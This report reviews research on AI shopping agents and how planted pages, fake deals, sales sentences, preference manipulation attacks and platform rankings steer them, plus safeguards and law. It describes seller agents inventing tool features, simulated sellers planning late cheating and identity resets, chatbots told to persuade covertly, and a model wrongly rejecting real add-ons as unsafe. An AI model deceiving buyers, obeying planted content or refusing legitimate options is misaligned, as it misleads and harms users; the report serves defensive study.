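In Manic's test, the three companies' top models together bought the fake on 13% of trips, compared with 52% for the middle models and 47% for the fast, cheap ones. Paying for a middle model instead of the cheapest didn't help, and with Google and OpenAI it made buying the fake slightly more likely. Opus 5.5 stood out even among the top models for avoiding the fake, and Manic could only guess that something in Anthropic's training makes it look for this kind of trick.

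Chen and colleagues also found that the planted pages succeeded more often against cheaper models from the same company. The success rate was 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. For DeepSeek, it was 9.1% against V4 Pro and 20.1% against V4 Flash. The researchers warn that cheaper tiers can be less safe without users knowing. The company mattered more than the tier, though. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 21.2%, about three times the 6.4% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano.

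A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists bad advice. In the tests by Robinson and colleagues, a model's performance on a task without advice did not significantly predict its performance under bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the study, lost 75 points to bad advice in the download task and only 10 in the software task.

A model that does well in one setting may not do well in another. Only 0.8% of the planted pages in the main test fooled GPT-5.4 mini. Chen and colleagues then ran a smaller test, with ten questions about which add-on to install for an AI assistant called OpenClaw. When three planted sources recommended an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it all ten times and gave the command to install it. In a wider version of this test, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

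Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of them. But when Chen and colleagues asked the ten OpenClaw questions with only genuine search results, the model gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons, which are real, as fabricated or unsafe. A shopping agent with the same habit would reject the $6 candle, but it might also reject an honest new shop it didn't recognize.

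## What sellers and platforms gain from steering agents

### What one sentence earns

In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, adding the best-seller sentence to the listing for a $130 pair of headphones offset a price increase of about $17 when GPT-4o was choosing. A seller could therefore add the sentence, raise the price to about $147 and keep an even chance of selection, and the buyer would have no reason to suspect that the sentence was why the pair cost more.

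Raising the price is not the most profitable way to use the sentence, though. Suppose each pair costs the seller $90:

| Seller's choice | Price | Selection share | Profit per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | $130 | 50% | $20.00 |
| Sentence and higher price | $147 | 50% | $28.50 |
| Sentence at the old price | $130 | 100% | $40.00 |

The seller might do even better with a very small price rise. In the last row, the buyer pays nothing extra, but the rival loses because its equally good headphones stop selling. The rival can win back half the sales by cutting its price to about $115, or it can add its own sentence for free.

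Sellers also gain by testing several sentences before choosing one. Buecheler and colleagues compared nine cues, and the best beat the average by 13.3 points because a few cues had large effects and many had almost none. The four popularity sentences in the main audit show the same pattern for headphones. A seller who picked one at random would gain a price-equivalent of 9.1% on average, while a seller who tested all four and used the best would gain 21.4%.

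Part of the winner's lead in such a contest is usually luck, but the 13.3 points come from new trials run afterward. With the audit's usual number of trials, the search requires about 8,600 one-word answers from the model.

### A race that leaves every seller worse off

Rivals can run the same search. Suppose that two camera makers can each post honest pages or pages that manipulate the agent. The invented figures below show how often an agent recommends the first maker's camera per 100 requests:

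| | Rival is honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First maker is honest | 60 | 20 |
| First maker manipulates | 80 | 40 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 20 recommendations by manipulating, whatever its rival does, but if both manipulate, each gets 40 instead of the 60 each would get if both were honest.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) introduced preference manipulation attacks and tested them on two live services, Bing and Perplexity. Each service was asked to choose among four competing products, while the number of product pages carrying an attack varied. A seller gained by attacking no matter how many rivals were doing so, yet all the products ended up being recommended less often than when nobody attacked. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product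 when it encountered several attacks.

The first attacker gained a lot. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. In another test, Bing recommended both of two invented cameras every time until an attack promoted one of them. That camera's rate could not rise above 100%, so its whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

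The researchers put the products on their own website and told the search engines to look there, which real shoppers don't do. Their attacks were also mostly hidden instructions, which current models largely ignore. But the dilemma arises as long as some form of steering still works, and false evidence and sales claims still work.

Sellers compete repeatedly, which gives them a reason for restraint. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses the race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round. In the camera example, a maker that breaks a truce gains 20 recommendations once, then loses 20 in every later round because its rival retaliates. The maker does at least as well by keeping the truce if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

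Capping the success rate of attacks barely weakens the incentive, according to that analysis. This may be because the cap reduces the gain and the loss equally. In the example, if attacks work only half the time, both the gain from breaking the truce and the loss from retaliation fall to 10, so the break-even point stays at one half. A cost per attack works better because the attacker pays it even when the attack fails. At a 50% success rate, a cost equal to 10 recommendations wipes out the gain. The paper suggests that search engines should make repeated manipulation increasingly expensive and reward sellers with a long honest record.

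### Seller agents that exaggerate without being told to

Sellers who hand their listings to an agent can enter this race without deciding to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real data-collection tools. Ten tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, such as their price or bestseller rank, and ten others competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers ran every tool on every target beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions on each platform.

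Each tool had a seller agent that knew what the tool returned, saw all the rival descriptions and learned how often buyers had picked each tool. It was instructed to get its tool selected more often, and the instruction didn't mention rivals or honesty. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

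All five seller models added false claims about what their tools could do. The table shows how often buyers picked the most capable tool on each platform by the end, averaged over the two buyers.

| Seller model | Amazon (63% at the start) | Instagram (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
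| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With the first four models, the harm fell mostly on the best seller. Its lost sales went to other capable tools, and in 11 of the 16 markets buyers got more answers at the end than at the start, probably because longer lists of features helped them match tools to questions.

The Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers also made the market much worse for buyers. They claimed features that were missing from the sample output they had, and they copied the most popular descriptions until most tools sounded alike. Buyers then took the first tool listed 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, their success rate dropped from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. One of the winning tools was a database of seller contacts that could not answer any of the questions. Buyers picked it only in rounds when its description called it a product scraper.

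Gemini's exaggeration became mild when the sellers' instructions included one added sentence asking them to claim only what their tools return. Telling the sellers that revenue depended entirely on selection made it worse. But the vendor writes those instructions and profits from the exaggeration, so Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms display their own records of what each tool returns. The buyers in this market had no memory and saw no ratings, so disappointing one buyer didn't hurt a seller's chances with the next.

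### Ratings and warrants

Ratings alone did not keep sellers honest in TruthMarketTwin, a simulation in which GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes the simulation. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers compete only on what they make and what they claim. A seller earns $4 by selling a good product honestly, $1 by selling a poor one honestly and $6 by selling a poor one as good. The cheated buyer loses $4 and can leave a bad rating.

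Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, the sellers' answers also showed that they intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity.

The second version of the market added warrants. A seller could back its claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller who cheats earns $6 if the buyer doesn't challenge and loses $2 if the buyer does. If buyers challenge a share c of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once c exceeds 25%.

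| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes among them | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Sellers gained too, because buyers bought more. Warrants helped less when the researchers told sellers that a price war had begun. The market with warrants then had 8.0 fakes per run, compared with 9.8 with ratings alone.

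The figures are rough because each condition had five runs. In the price-war runs, where sellers could also message each other, the ratings-only market had far fewer fakes than the 45.8 in the table. Something other than warrants therefore has a large effect on the number of fakes, and Lei and colleagues did not isolate it. Warrants also work only for claims that someone can check after the sale, such as "waterproof" or "10,000 sold", and not for "a product that people love".

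### When the platform and the sellers both learn

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what earns them money. The platform decides how far its ranking depends on sellers' bids instead of quality, which product gets a badge and whether to place a decoy. Sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. The agent gives each product a score:

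U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + B

It then chooses by the logit formula. B is the sum of the agent's biases, and Affonso took their sizes from earlier research:

| Bias | Added to the score | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top three places | 0.90 | ACES |
| First place | a further 0.40 | Tests of how models find facts in long texts |
| Last place | 0.15 | The same tests |
| Platform badge | 1.20 | Studies of human shoppers |
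| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | Advertising research |
| Manipulated description | 0.50 per level, up to three, and less in places the agent notices less | A study of biases in language models |
| Target of a decoy | 0.40 | Research on people, and tests that found decoy effects in early instruction-tuned models |

The weights on quality and price are assumptions. The decoy's 0.40 is effectively an assumption too, because no published experiment has measured how a decoy affects a shopping agent.

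When both sides learned, the buyers' benefit (quality minus price) was 37.1% lower than in a market with honest sellers and a ranking by quality. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. Adding these separate effects predicts a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned. The platform's ranking lets sellers buy the places where manipulation works best. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, because companies at different levels of the market exploit the same weaknesses without any agreement that a competition authority could find.

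The effect of sellers' manipulation on buyers changed sharply with the ranking rule. Manipulation helped buyers slightly as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, apparently because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. It did buyers great harm when only bids counted. The strength of the decoy bias was invented, but it hardly matters to these results, since a market with that bias alone did buyers no harm.

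The assumed weights on quality and price matter much more. With Affonso's prices and qualities, the best product scores only 0.05 more than the worst before biases are added, while being listed first adds 1.30. An agent with no biases would therefore choose almost at random. The formula gives its buyers a benefit of about 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the honest market and 0.19 in the exploited one. The honest market does well only because the platform puts the best product first and the agent follows the order. The 37.1% is thus what buyers lose when the platform stops using the agent's biases in their favour. Real models put far more weight on ratings and price than this formula does.

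The simulated platform also loses nothing by steering buyers badly, because the agent always buys one of the six products and the platform earns money only from the winner's bid. A real platform would lose some buyers to competitors, so the simulation probably overstates how much a platform would steer them.

### A market in which the agent always chooses well

In their mathematical model of a market, Guo and colleagues instead assume that the agent always picks the best product for the buyer. Position, badges and wording therefore have no effect, and sellers can compete only on price.

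Even this agent, which values quality fully, can raise prices. In the market without AI, price stands out when people compare the platform's two products, so they count quality at only a fraction of its worth, and sellers have to lower their prices by the same proportion. If people count quality at 70% of its worth, both products cost 30% less than they would if people judged correctly, and everyone still buys the same products. The agent removes this discount. Whether prices rise depends on how much competition it brings in from products outside the platform.

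The platform earns a commission on the products it hosts. If it hosts the two best products, it does at least as well with an AI agent that chooses for the buyer as with one that draws up a shortlist. But an agent that chooses for the buyer can leave both the platform and buyers as a group worse off than the platform's best arrangement without AI.

The theory's assumption of a perfect agent holds up in one narrow case, when products differ only in price. In the price audit, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B almost never chose an identical product that cost 10% more, though GPT-4o mini did so 35% of the time. A single sentence was enough to make GPT-4o accept a higher price. It also usually missed the higher-rated product when ratings differed by 0.1 stars, and several models from late 2026 bought about half of the fake deals they were shown. The theory also assumes that the agent knows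 the buyer's tastes, but a request for "coffee beans" does not reveal them.

Newer models may come closer to the theory, but any sensitivity to cues gives sellers a way to win sales without cutting prices. Neither theory covers that case. Affonso models a biased agent but fixes prices, while Guo and colleagues let sellers set prices but assume an unbiased agent. The headphone example suggests that cues would shift sales at first and prices would rise only if rivals did not respond.

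### Market share that depends on the model

An agent's default preferences can decide a brand's sales even without any manipulation. In ACES, models often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some others. A poster by Allouah and colleagues extends the comparison to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These models also divided their purchases differently among the same products. The researchers see a risk that sales will concentrate on a few sellers.

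These shares can change suddenly. The Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was updated. If agents on that model handled a fifth of a shop's fitness-watch sales, the update would have reduced the Versa's share of all the shop's fitness-watch sales by 5 percentage points. Its maker could not have prevented this with a better price or description, because it would not have known that the change was coming.

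The Shopify test by Search Engine Journal found similar differences on a live catalogue, using 1,980 picks from Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In three of the six product searches, the store that got the order depended on the model. For running shoes, Haiku and Opus mostly chose a Brooks shoe from one shop, while Sonnet mostly chose an Adidas shoe from another.

Haiku and Sonnet gave about half their picks to the product with the most reviews. Opus never favoured that product in the six searches, and it called its choice "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 picks. A preference for the most-reviewed product could entrench sellers who are already ahead. Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher, so they are more likely to reach the list. Haiku and Sonnet are then more likely to buy them, and each purchase can lead to another review. The test did not follow sales over time,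 so this loop is only a possibility.

Ranking first in the catalogue helped a product little in those searches. Haiku picked the top-ranked product 8% of the time, Opus 20% and Sonnet never. A second experiment tested the effect of order directly, using eight skincare searches. For each search, each model saw the 20 results ten times in Shopify's order and ten times in reverse. Haiku picked the catalogue's top product in 28 of 80 trials when it was listed first and in 11 of 80 when it was listed last. Sonnet's count fell from 15 to 11, which could be chance.

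Nearly all of the clear effect came from two searches. When the list was reversed and the top product came last, all three models almost stopped picking it in the mineral sunscreen search, as did Haiku and Opus in the lip balm search. None of the models mentioned position in its reasons, so a seller reading them would conclude that its product had lost on merit. Because reversing the list moves every product at once, the test cannot show whether the top product lost picks because it was last or because a rival moved up.

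### The agent owner's own interest

The company that runs the agent can also sell influence, and Princeton's eBook experiment with 2,012 people shows how well this can work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Some people used a search page and others used a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, everyone had to say whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The detection score is the average accuracy of those answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

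| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

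Placement alone had little effect. The rate of sponsored choices on the search page was 22.4%, not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. The chatbot's rate without persuasion was 26.8%, which was significantly above chance but not significantly higher than the search page's. Most of the steering came from the chatbot's persuasive wording, and the five models did not differ significantly. An owner who earned a commission on every sponsored choice would collect 2.7 times as much from the persuasive chatbot as from the search page. Labels and a warning reduced that only by a small, statistically insignificant amount. Concealing the persuasion reduced sponsored choices by about a third but made the steering much harder to notice.

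Users did little to punish the owner. Persuasion did not make them significantly more likely to swap their book for $1, and when Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their books was only about 5 percentage points lower. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. An owner who promoted whatever paid the highest commission could do more harm, especially with goods that cost more than an eBook.

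An agent that chooses the product itself doesn't need to persuade the user, because the user sees only the product it picked. Affonso proposes barring any one company from running a marketplace, setting its ranking and controlling an affiliated shopping agent at the same time. That would break up Amazon's arrangement, but it wouldn't affect the commissions that Shopify offers to outside developers.

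## What instructions and safeguards change

Shoppers write the request an agent receives, though they can't change how a platform ranks its results or what sellers write. In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues reran their ACES experiment with additions to the agent's instructions. One version told the models to ignore a product's position and judge listings only by title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". Another kept these instructions and added a sentence saying that the user was price sensitive.

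The table shows the price changes equivalent to moving from the bottom row to the top and to gaining the "Overall Pick" badge, calculated from the published weights.

| Model and advantage | Standard instructions | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 40% | 23% | −3% |
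| Claude Sonnet 4, badge | 79% | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, badge | 64% | 39% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, badge | 205% | 107% | 4% |

As with the other price-equivalents from ACES, only the rough size of the largest figures is meaningful. Telling the models to ignore position left most of the position effect in place, and may have strengthened it when Claude read a JSON list. In that format, Claude's position weights imply that it would pick the first of eight identical listings 30% of the time under the standard instructions and 35% of the time when told to ignore position.

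The sentence about price had a much larger effect, probably because it gave the models a criterion for choosing. Position mostly matters when options are otherwise tied, and ties are rare when a model gives price a lot of weight.

The sentence also made the models give less weight to quality. Under the standard instructions, an extra 0.1 star offset a price about 32% higher for Claude and 64% higher for GPT-4.1. For a price-sensitive user, it offset a price only 4% or 5% higher. Someone who mentions a tight budget but still wants a decent lamp may get a cheaper lamp than they had in mind.

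### Preferences that work like switches

In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues gave six models a one-sentence description of the shopper. Some descriptions were of a shopper who had a tight budget or one who would pay more for a better product. Others covered whether the shopper valued high customer ratings or trusted expert recommendations.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that a shopper's stated preference works more like a switch than a fine adjustment. When the shopper distrusted experts, the sentences the researchers had inserted on product pages lost nearly all their effect, while price and rating kept theirs. When the shopper valued experts, the models almost always picked the product with the inserted sentence and mostly stopped responding to price and rating.

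This helps a shopper whose sentence describes exactly what they want. But someone who says they value expert opinion presumably means real experts, and the agents followed a line of text that any seller could have typed. People's preferences are also rarely absolute. A shopper who cares about ratings would usually still want to know that one product costs twice as much as another.

Firm limits avoid some of this trouble because they rule products out instead of changing how much each attribute counts. Allouah and colleagues tested whether models could keep to a budget, colour or brand when only one listing on the page qualified. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and the newer Gemini Flash models almost never failed.

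### "Best value" and the fake deal

A more specific request can also make things worse. In the experiment with the $6 candle and other fake deals, every shopper gave a budget, but the rest of the request came in three versions. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* gives the results across all nine models:

| Request | Trips on which the agent bought the fake |
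|---|---|
| No preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |

The fake had the highest rating and the lowest price on the list, so an agent told to look for value had good reason to pick it if it believed those numbers. Asking about price protects shoppers from badges and listing order, which have little to do with price, but leaves them more exposed to sellers who lie about the product. No published test seems to have tried a request that covers both risks, such as "the best value from a shop with a track record".

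Money.ca reports on a study in which details of a person's socio-economic status could push agents towards more expensive products, and it advises shoppers to limit what they reveal. But an agent with no information about the user has to guess what they need. ChatGPT's shopping research tool asks about budget, recipient and important features before it searches, and it can also draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Questions about the purchase seem a better source than memory, because the answers bear directly on the choice and reveal less about how much the user could afford.

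### When looking costs something

An agent can compare only the details it looks up. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop that reveals one detail per request. According to a Market Business News report on the October 2026 revision of their working paper, eight models chose between coffee products. Looking up a detail was sometimes free and sometimes carried a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

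| Goal | Free to look | $10 per detail |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

With the vague goal and the $10 cost, the models often skipped the package weight. Without the weight, a 12-ounce bag at $9 looks cheaper than a 32-ounce bag at $20, even though it costs 75 cents an ounce and the larger bag costs 62.5 cents. The models also skipped the cents, which the shop stored separately from the dollars. When Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, models could still leave out the weight.

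If the $10 were real, skipping a detail would be sensible, since nobody should spend $10 to save $4 on coffee. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models reason badly. It does show that the wording of the goal determines which details an agent treats as optional, and that agents given a specific goal mostly still pursue it even when the cost is absurd.

Real agents face smaller burdens, such as waiting for another page to load or paying for another model call. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) suggests that models handle such burdens poorly on their own. Alibaba's qwen-plus had to choose which paid tools to use on 67 tasks, and it gathered enough information on only 39% of them in one setting and 31% in another. The test used one model and one prompt, so it supports the Tool-Lab result only loosely. A developer could avoid the problem by requiring the agent to fetch price, quantity,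 shipping and return terms for every product it seriously considers.

### Shuffling the list and choosing again

An agent can cancel out position effects by seeing the same list in several orders and choosing the product that does best overall. Suppose three lamps have scores of 1.0 (A), 0.6 (B) and 0 (C) in a logit model, and first place on the list adds 1.2. If the platform lists B first, B's score rises to 1.8. The exponentials are then 2.72 for A, 6.05 for B and 1 for C, so the agent chooses B 62% of the time although A is the better lamp.

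The agent now makes the choice three times, with each lamp listed first once. A's shares are 76%, 28% and 35%, which average 46%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. In the second-to-last row, C acts as a decoy that adds 0.6 to B's score. In the last row, C's seller invents a rating that adds 2 to C's score. Both increases are made up for this example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
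| B always first | 27.8% | 61.9% | 10.2% |
| Each lamp first once | 46.2% | 33.5% | 20.3% |
| Each lamp first once, C is a decoy for B | 38.4% | 45.0% | 16.6% |
| Each lamp first once, C has a false rating | 25.2% | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Averaging over list orders counters position bias because each product gets a turn in first place. The decoy and the false rating appear in every order, so their effects don't average out. In the fake-deal experiment, averaging over the orders lowers the rate of fake purchases from 65%, when the fake came first, to 37%.

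Repeating a choice and taking the majority helps only when the model is right more often than not. If a model buys the fake on 60% of tries, an agent that goes with the majority of five independent tries buys it 68% of the time.

The agent itself has to repeat the choice with the listings in different orders. A platform that shuffles its results once per search treats sellers more fairly, but each shopper still gets a single order and whatever bias comes with it. The 6,156 shopping trips in the fake-deal experiment cost $69.97 in model fees, or about a cent each, so choosing among ten listings in ten orders would cost roughly 11 cents. Repeating the choice doesn't help an agent that accepts the first offer to arrive, as many did in Magentic Marketplace, unless the agent first waits for the other offers.

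### Removing badges and sales text

A developer can also strip badges and promotional sentences from the listings before the model reads them, which is more reliable than warning the model about them. In Wang's *Advertising to Agents*, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners reduced the share of picks going to the tool with sales copy for only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the share fell by 12 percentage points.

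The same study comes closest to testing the extraction of attributes into a table before choosing. Labelled fields helped GPT-5.4 nano mainly by reducing the effect of praise, but they also made it depend less on order. With prose and praise, nano picked the capable tool 71 points more often when it came second than when it came first. With fields alone, the gap was 20 points.

Some of the errors came from units. Nano did worst when the task involved a 300 MB file and the tools listed limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. It did much better when the limit was in the same unit as the request and far from the amount needed. Six applications are too few to be sure of the cause, but a catalogue could convert everything to one unit, such as price per ounce for coffee, without losing information.

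A table is not enough to protect an agent, though. The JSON lists in ACES were structured, yet the models still favoured products listed early and responded to the badge more strongly than on the page. Labelled fields remove the seller's phrasing but keep the seller's numbers, and the fake deals also came in such fields, in the format that Shopify sends to agents.

Removing badges also deprives the agent of useful information when the badges are accurate. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to rate products without badges first, then use badges only to choose between products it rated about equally. Nobody seems to have tested this on shopping agents.

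### Letting a formula choose

A stricter safeguard takes the final decision away from the model. The model turns the shopper's request into a scoring rule before it sees any listings, and ordinary arithmetic applies the rule. Suppose a shopper would pay $50 for each extra star. The three lamps from the decoy example then score as follows:

| Lamp | Price | Rating | Score (50 × rating − price) |
|---|---|---|---|
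| A | $60 | 4.2 | 150 |
| B | $90 | 4.7 | 145 |
| D, the decoy | $100 | 4.6 | 130 |

The agent buys A regardless of whether D is on the list, how the products are ordered, or which ones have badges. A language model that compares the products in pairs is not guaranteed to do the same.

However, the rule has to put the right value on a star. At $70 a star, B would win by $5. Few shoppers know what a star is worth to them, so the model would have to guess, and its guess might change from day to day. A formula is also easy to cheat, because a seller who knows that ratings count can fake them, and at the rule's $50 a star, each false 0.1 star is worth $5.

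Fu and Hu (2026), in *Strategic Buying Agents*, offer some evidence for this division of labour. They studied when to buy products with fluctuating prices, using 48,933 recorded prices of 367 Amazon items. Language models did better when they selected a buying policy and supplied its inputs than when they decided directly whether to buy or wait. The study did not include sellers trying to steer the choice, so the protection against cues is inferred from the arithmetic and was not tested.

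### Checking before paying

To catch false numbers, an agent needs to check them against something the seller doesn't control. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which agents pay small amounts for verified product information. An agent would buy a fact only if it couldn't settle the question itself and the fact was worth more than its price.

The $6 candle shows how an agent could work that out. Suppose again that a candle is worth $30 to the shopper, the cheapest ordinary one costs $24, and the $6 deal has a 10% chance of being real. Without checking, the shopper does best to buy the ordinary candle, for a gain of $6. A reliable check lets the shopper buy the cheap candle if it is real, for a gain of $24, and the ordinary one otherwise. The average gain is then 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 6 = $7.80, which is $1.80 more than without the check, so the agent should pay up to $1.80 for it. The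 proposal depends on models having a good sense of what they don't know, which is on its own list of open challenges.

Free checks can help too, but their quality varies. The store's own page would have given reason to doubt the steel water bottle's 447,221 reviews. A web search may mislead an agent instead, because planted pages that seemed to agree with each other fooled many of the models Chen and colleagues tested.

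Having the agent go back and judge the shop before it pays looks promising. In ScamWorld, models that had paid scam sites could recognise most of them as scams when asked to look around again. But that was a separate test run after the payments, and nobody has yet measured how many bad purchases a check before payment would prevent or how many honest small shops it would block.

Most agents already ask the shopper to approve a purchase, which gives the shopper a chance to verify it, a retail analyst told CTV News in *Canadians are turning to AI for holiday shopping but plenty aren’t sold*. But the approval screen usually shows only the product the agent chose. If it also showed the two runners-up, with prices, the shopper could catch a bad choice when better options were on the agent's list. The shopper still wouldn't see products that never reached the list.

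Agents could also ask for approval whenever they have doubts, which they rarely did in the fake-deal experiment. This would be worth doing, but stopping at written doubts would have prevented only about 11% of the fake purchases (137 of 1,202). Agents may have had doubts more often, since some models don't show their reasoning. A fixed trigger, such as a price less than half that of every similar product, would have caught all six fakes without relying on the model's suspicion. However, a seller who knew the trigger could avoid it by charging a little more.

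A stronger model is the easiest safeguard to buy, but in that experiment only Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the fake every time. Checking with a second model may also be of limited use. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 ranked the same product first in only one of six searches. If disagreement triggered a warning, shoppers with vague requests would see a warning nearly every time.

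### Testing an agent before people rely on it

Most of these safeguards work on some models and not others, so a developer has to test its own agent. The main requirement for these tests is counterbalancing, which means showing every product and cue equally often in each position. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that any evaluation based on choices must control for the preference for the first position.

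Such tests are affordable. The 1,152 trials that Buecheler and colleagues used for one cue and one product category would cost about $13 at the fake-deal experiment's rate of about a cent per trip. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that models don't mention in their explanations. It found 52 across three datasets and seven models, at about $97 each. Reading an agent's reasons is a poor substitute for testing it. For example, the Claude models that changed their sunscreen choice when the list was reversed never mentioned order.

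An audit should test the agent with the instructions it will have in use. *Advertising to Agents* cites a 2026 experiment in which Wadi and Ma found that a model's treatment of sponsored listings depended on whom its standing instructions told it to serve. An audit of the model without those instructions would miss this effect. Outsiders rarely see the instructions, so usually only the developer can run the full audit, and it may have a commercial reason not to publish the results.

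Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing each model's sensitivity to position, price, ratings and badges, so that people could compare models and releases. The dashboards would need frequent updates, given how much Gemini 2.5 Flash changed with one release. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, a framework for measuring which brands a model favours. This would complement the dashboards, since badges can have no effect on a model's choices while it still favours one brand. Published profiles would also help sellers by showing them which cue to add for which model.

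Registries and catalogues could reduce the payoff from such tuning. In Wang's tests, four kinds of praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with GPT-5.4 nano and 10 with GPT-5.4 mini. With two competing tools, adding praise remains each provider's best move until it costs more than 92% of a fair share of the traffic with nano, or 82% with mini. Since writing a sentence costs almost nothing, a rule asking providers to be modest would probably fail. If the registry removes sales text and randomises the order, as Wang recommends, providers have no reason to write praise.

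### What the law covers

Existing consumer law deals better with lies than with steering. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC considers whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses a similar standard, the average consumer. An invented rating or award would probably break both laws even if only an agent read it, because a person pays for the product as a result.

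Undisclosed advertising is harder. The EU directive bans showing consumers paid placements in search results without clearly disclosing the payment. In the United States, FTC staff guidance from 2013 asks search engines to separate paid results from ordinary ones. Both suit a person looking at a results page. With an agent, the platform may label a paid placement properly in the data, but the agent may recommend the product without passing the label on. The user then sees an undisclosed advertisement even though the platform disclosed it to the agent. *Advertising to Agents* mentions the FTC's guidance on search advertising and endorsements but leaves open whether it applies to descriptions written for agents.

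The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* argues that the difficulty extends across consumer protection law, because false-advertising law, mandatory disclosures and trademarks all assume that a person is weighing the purchase. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher make a related argument in *The End of Shopping*. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, they accept that agents could improve competition and consumer satisfaction but see the agents' rise as a critical challenge for the law.

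A test based on misleading people is hardest to apply to truthful steering. A platform says nothing false when it puts a high-commission lamp in the position an agent favours, and neither does a seller who accurately writes that nine in ten buyers keep their headphones. A regulator could argue that exploiting a known weakness in someone's agent is unfair even if every word is true, but it would first have to show that the weakness exists and that the company knew of it. Counterbalanced audits could supply that evidence.

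Another approach would put the duty on the agent's developer. An opinion piece, The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, proposes holding AI agents to fiduciary standards and conflict-of-interest rules like those for human advisers who must put their clients first. It argues that if developers objected that their models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee good faith, that would be a reason not to deploy the agents rather than a reason not to regulate them.

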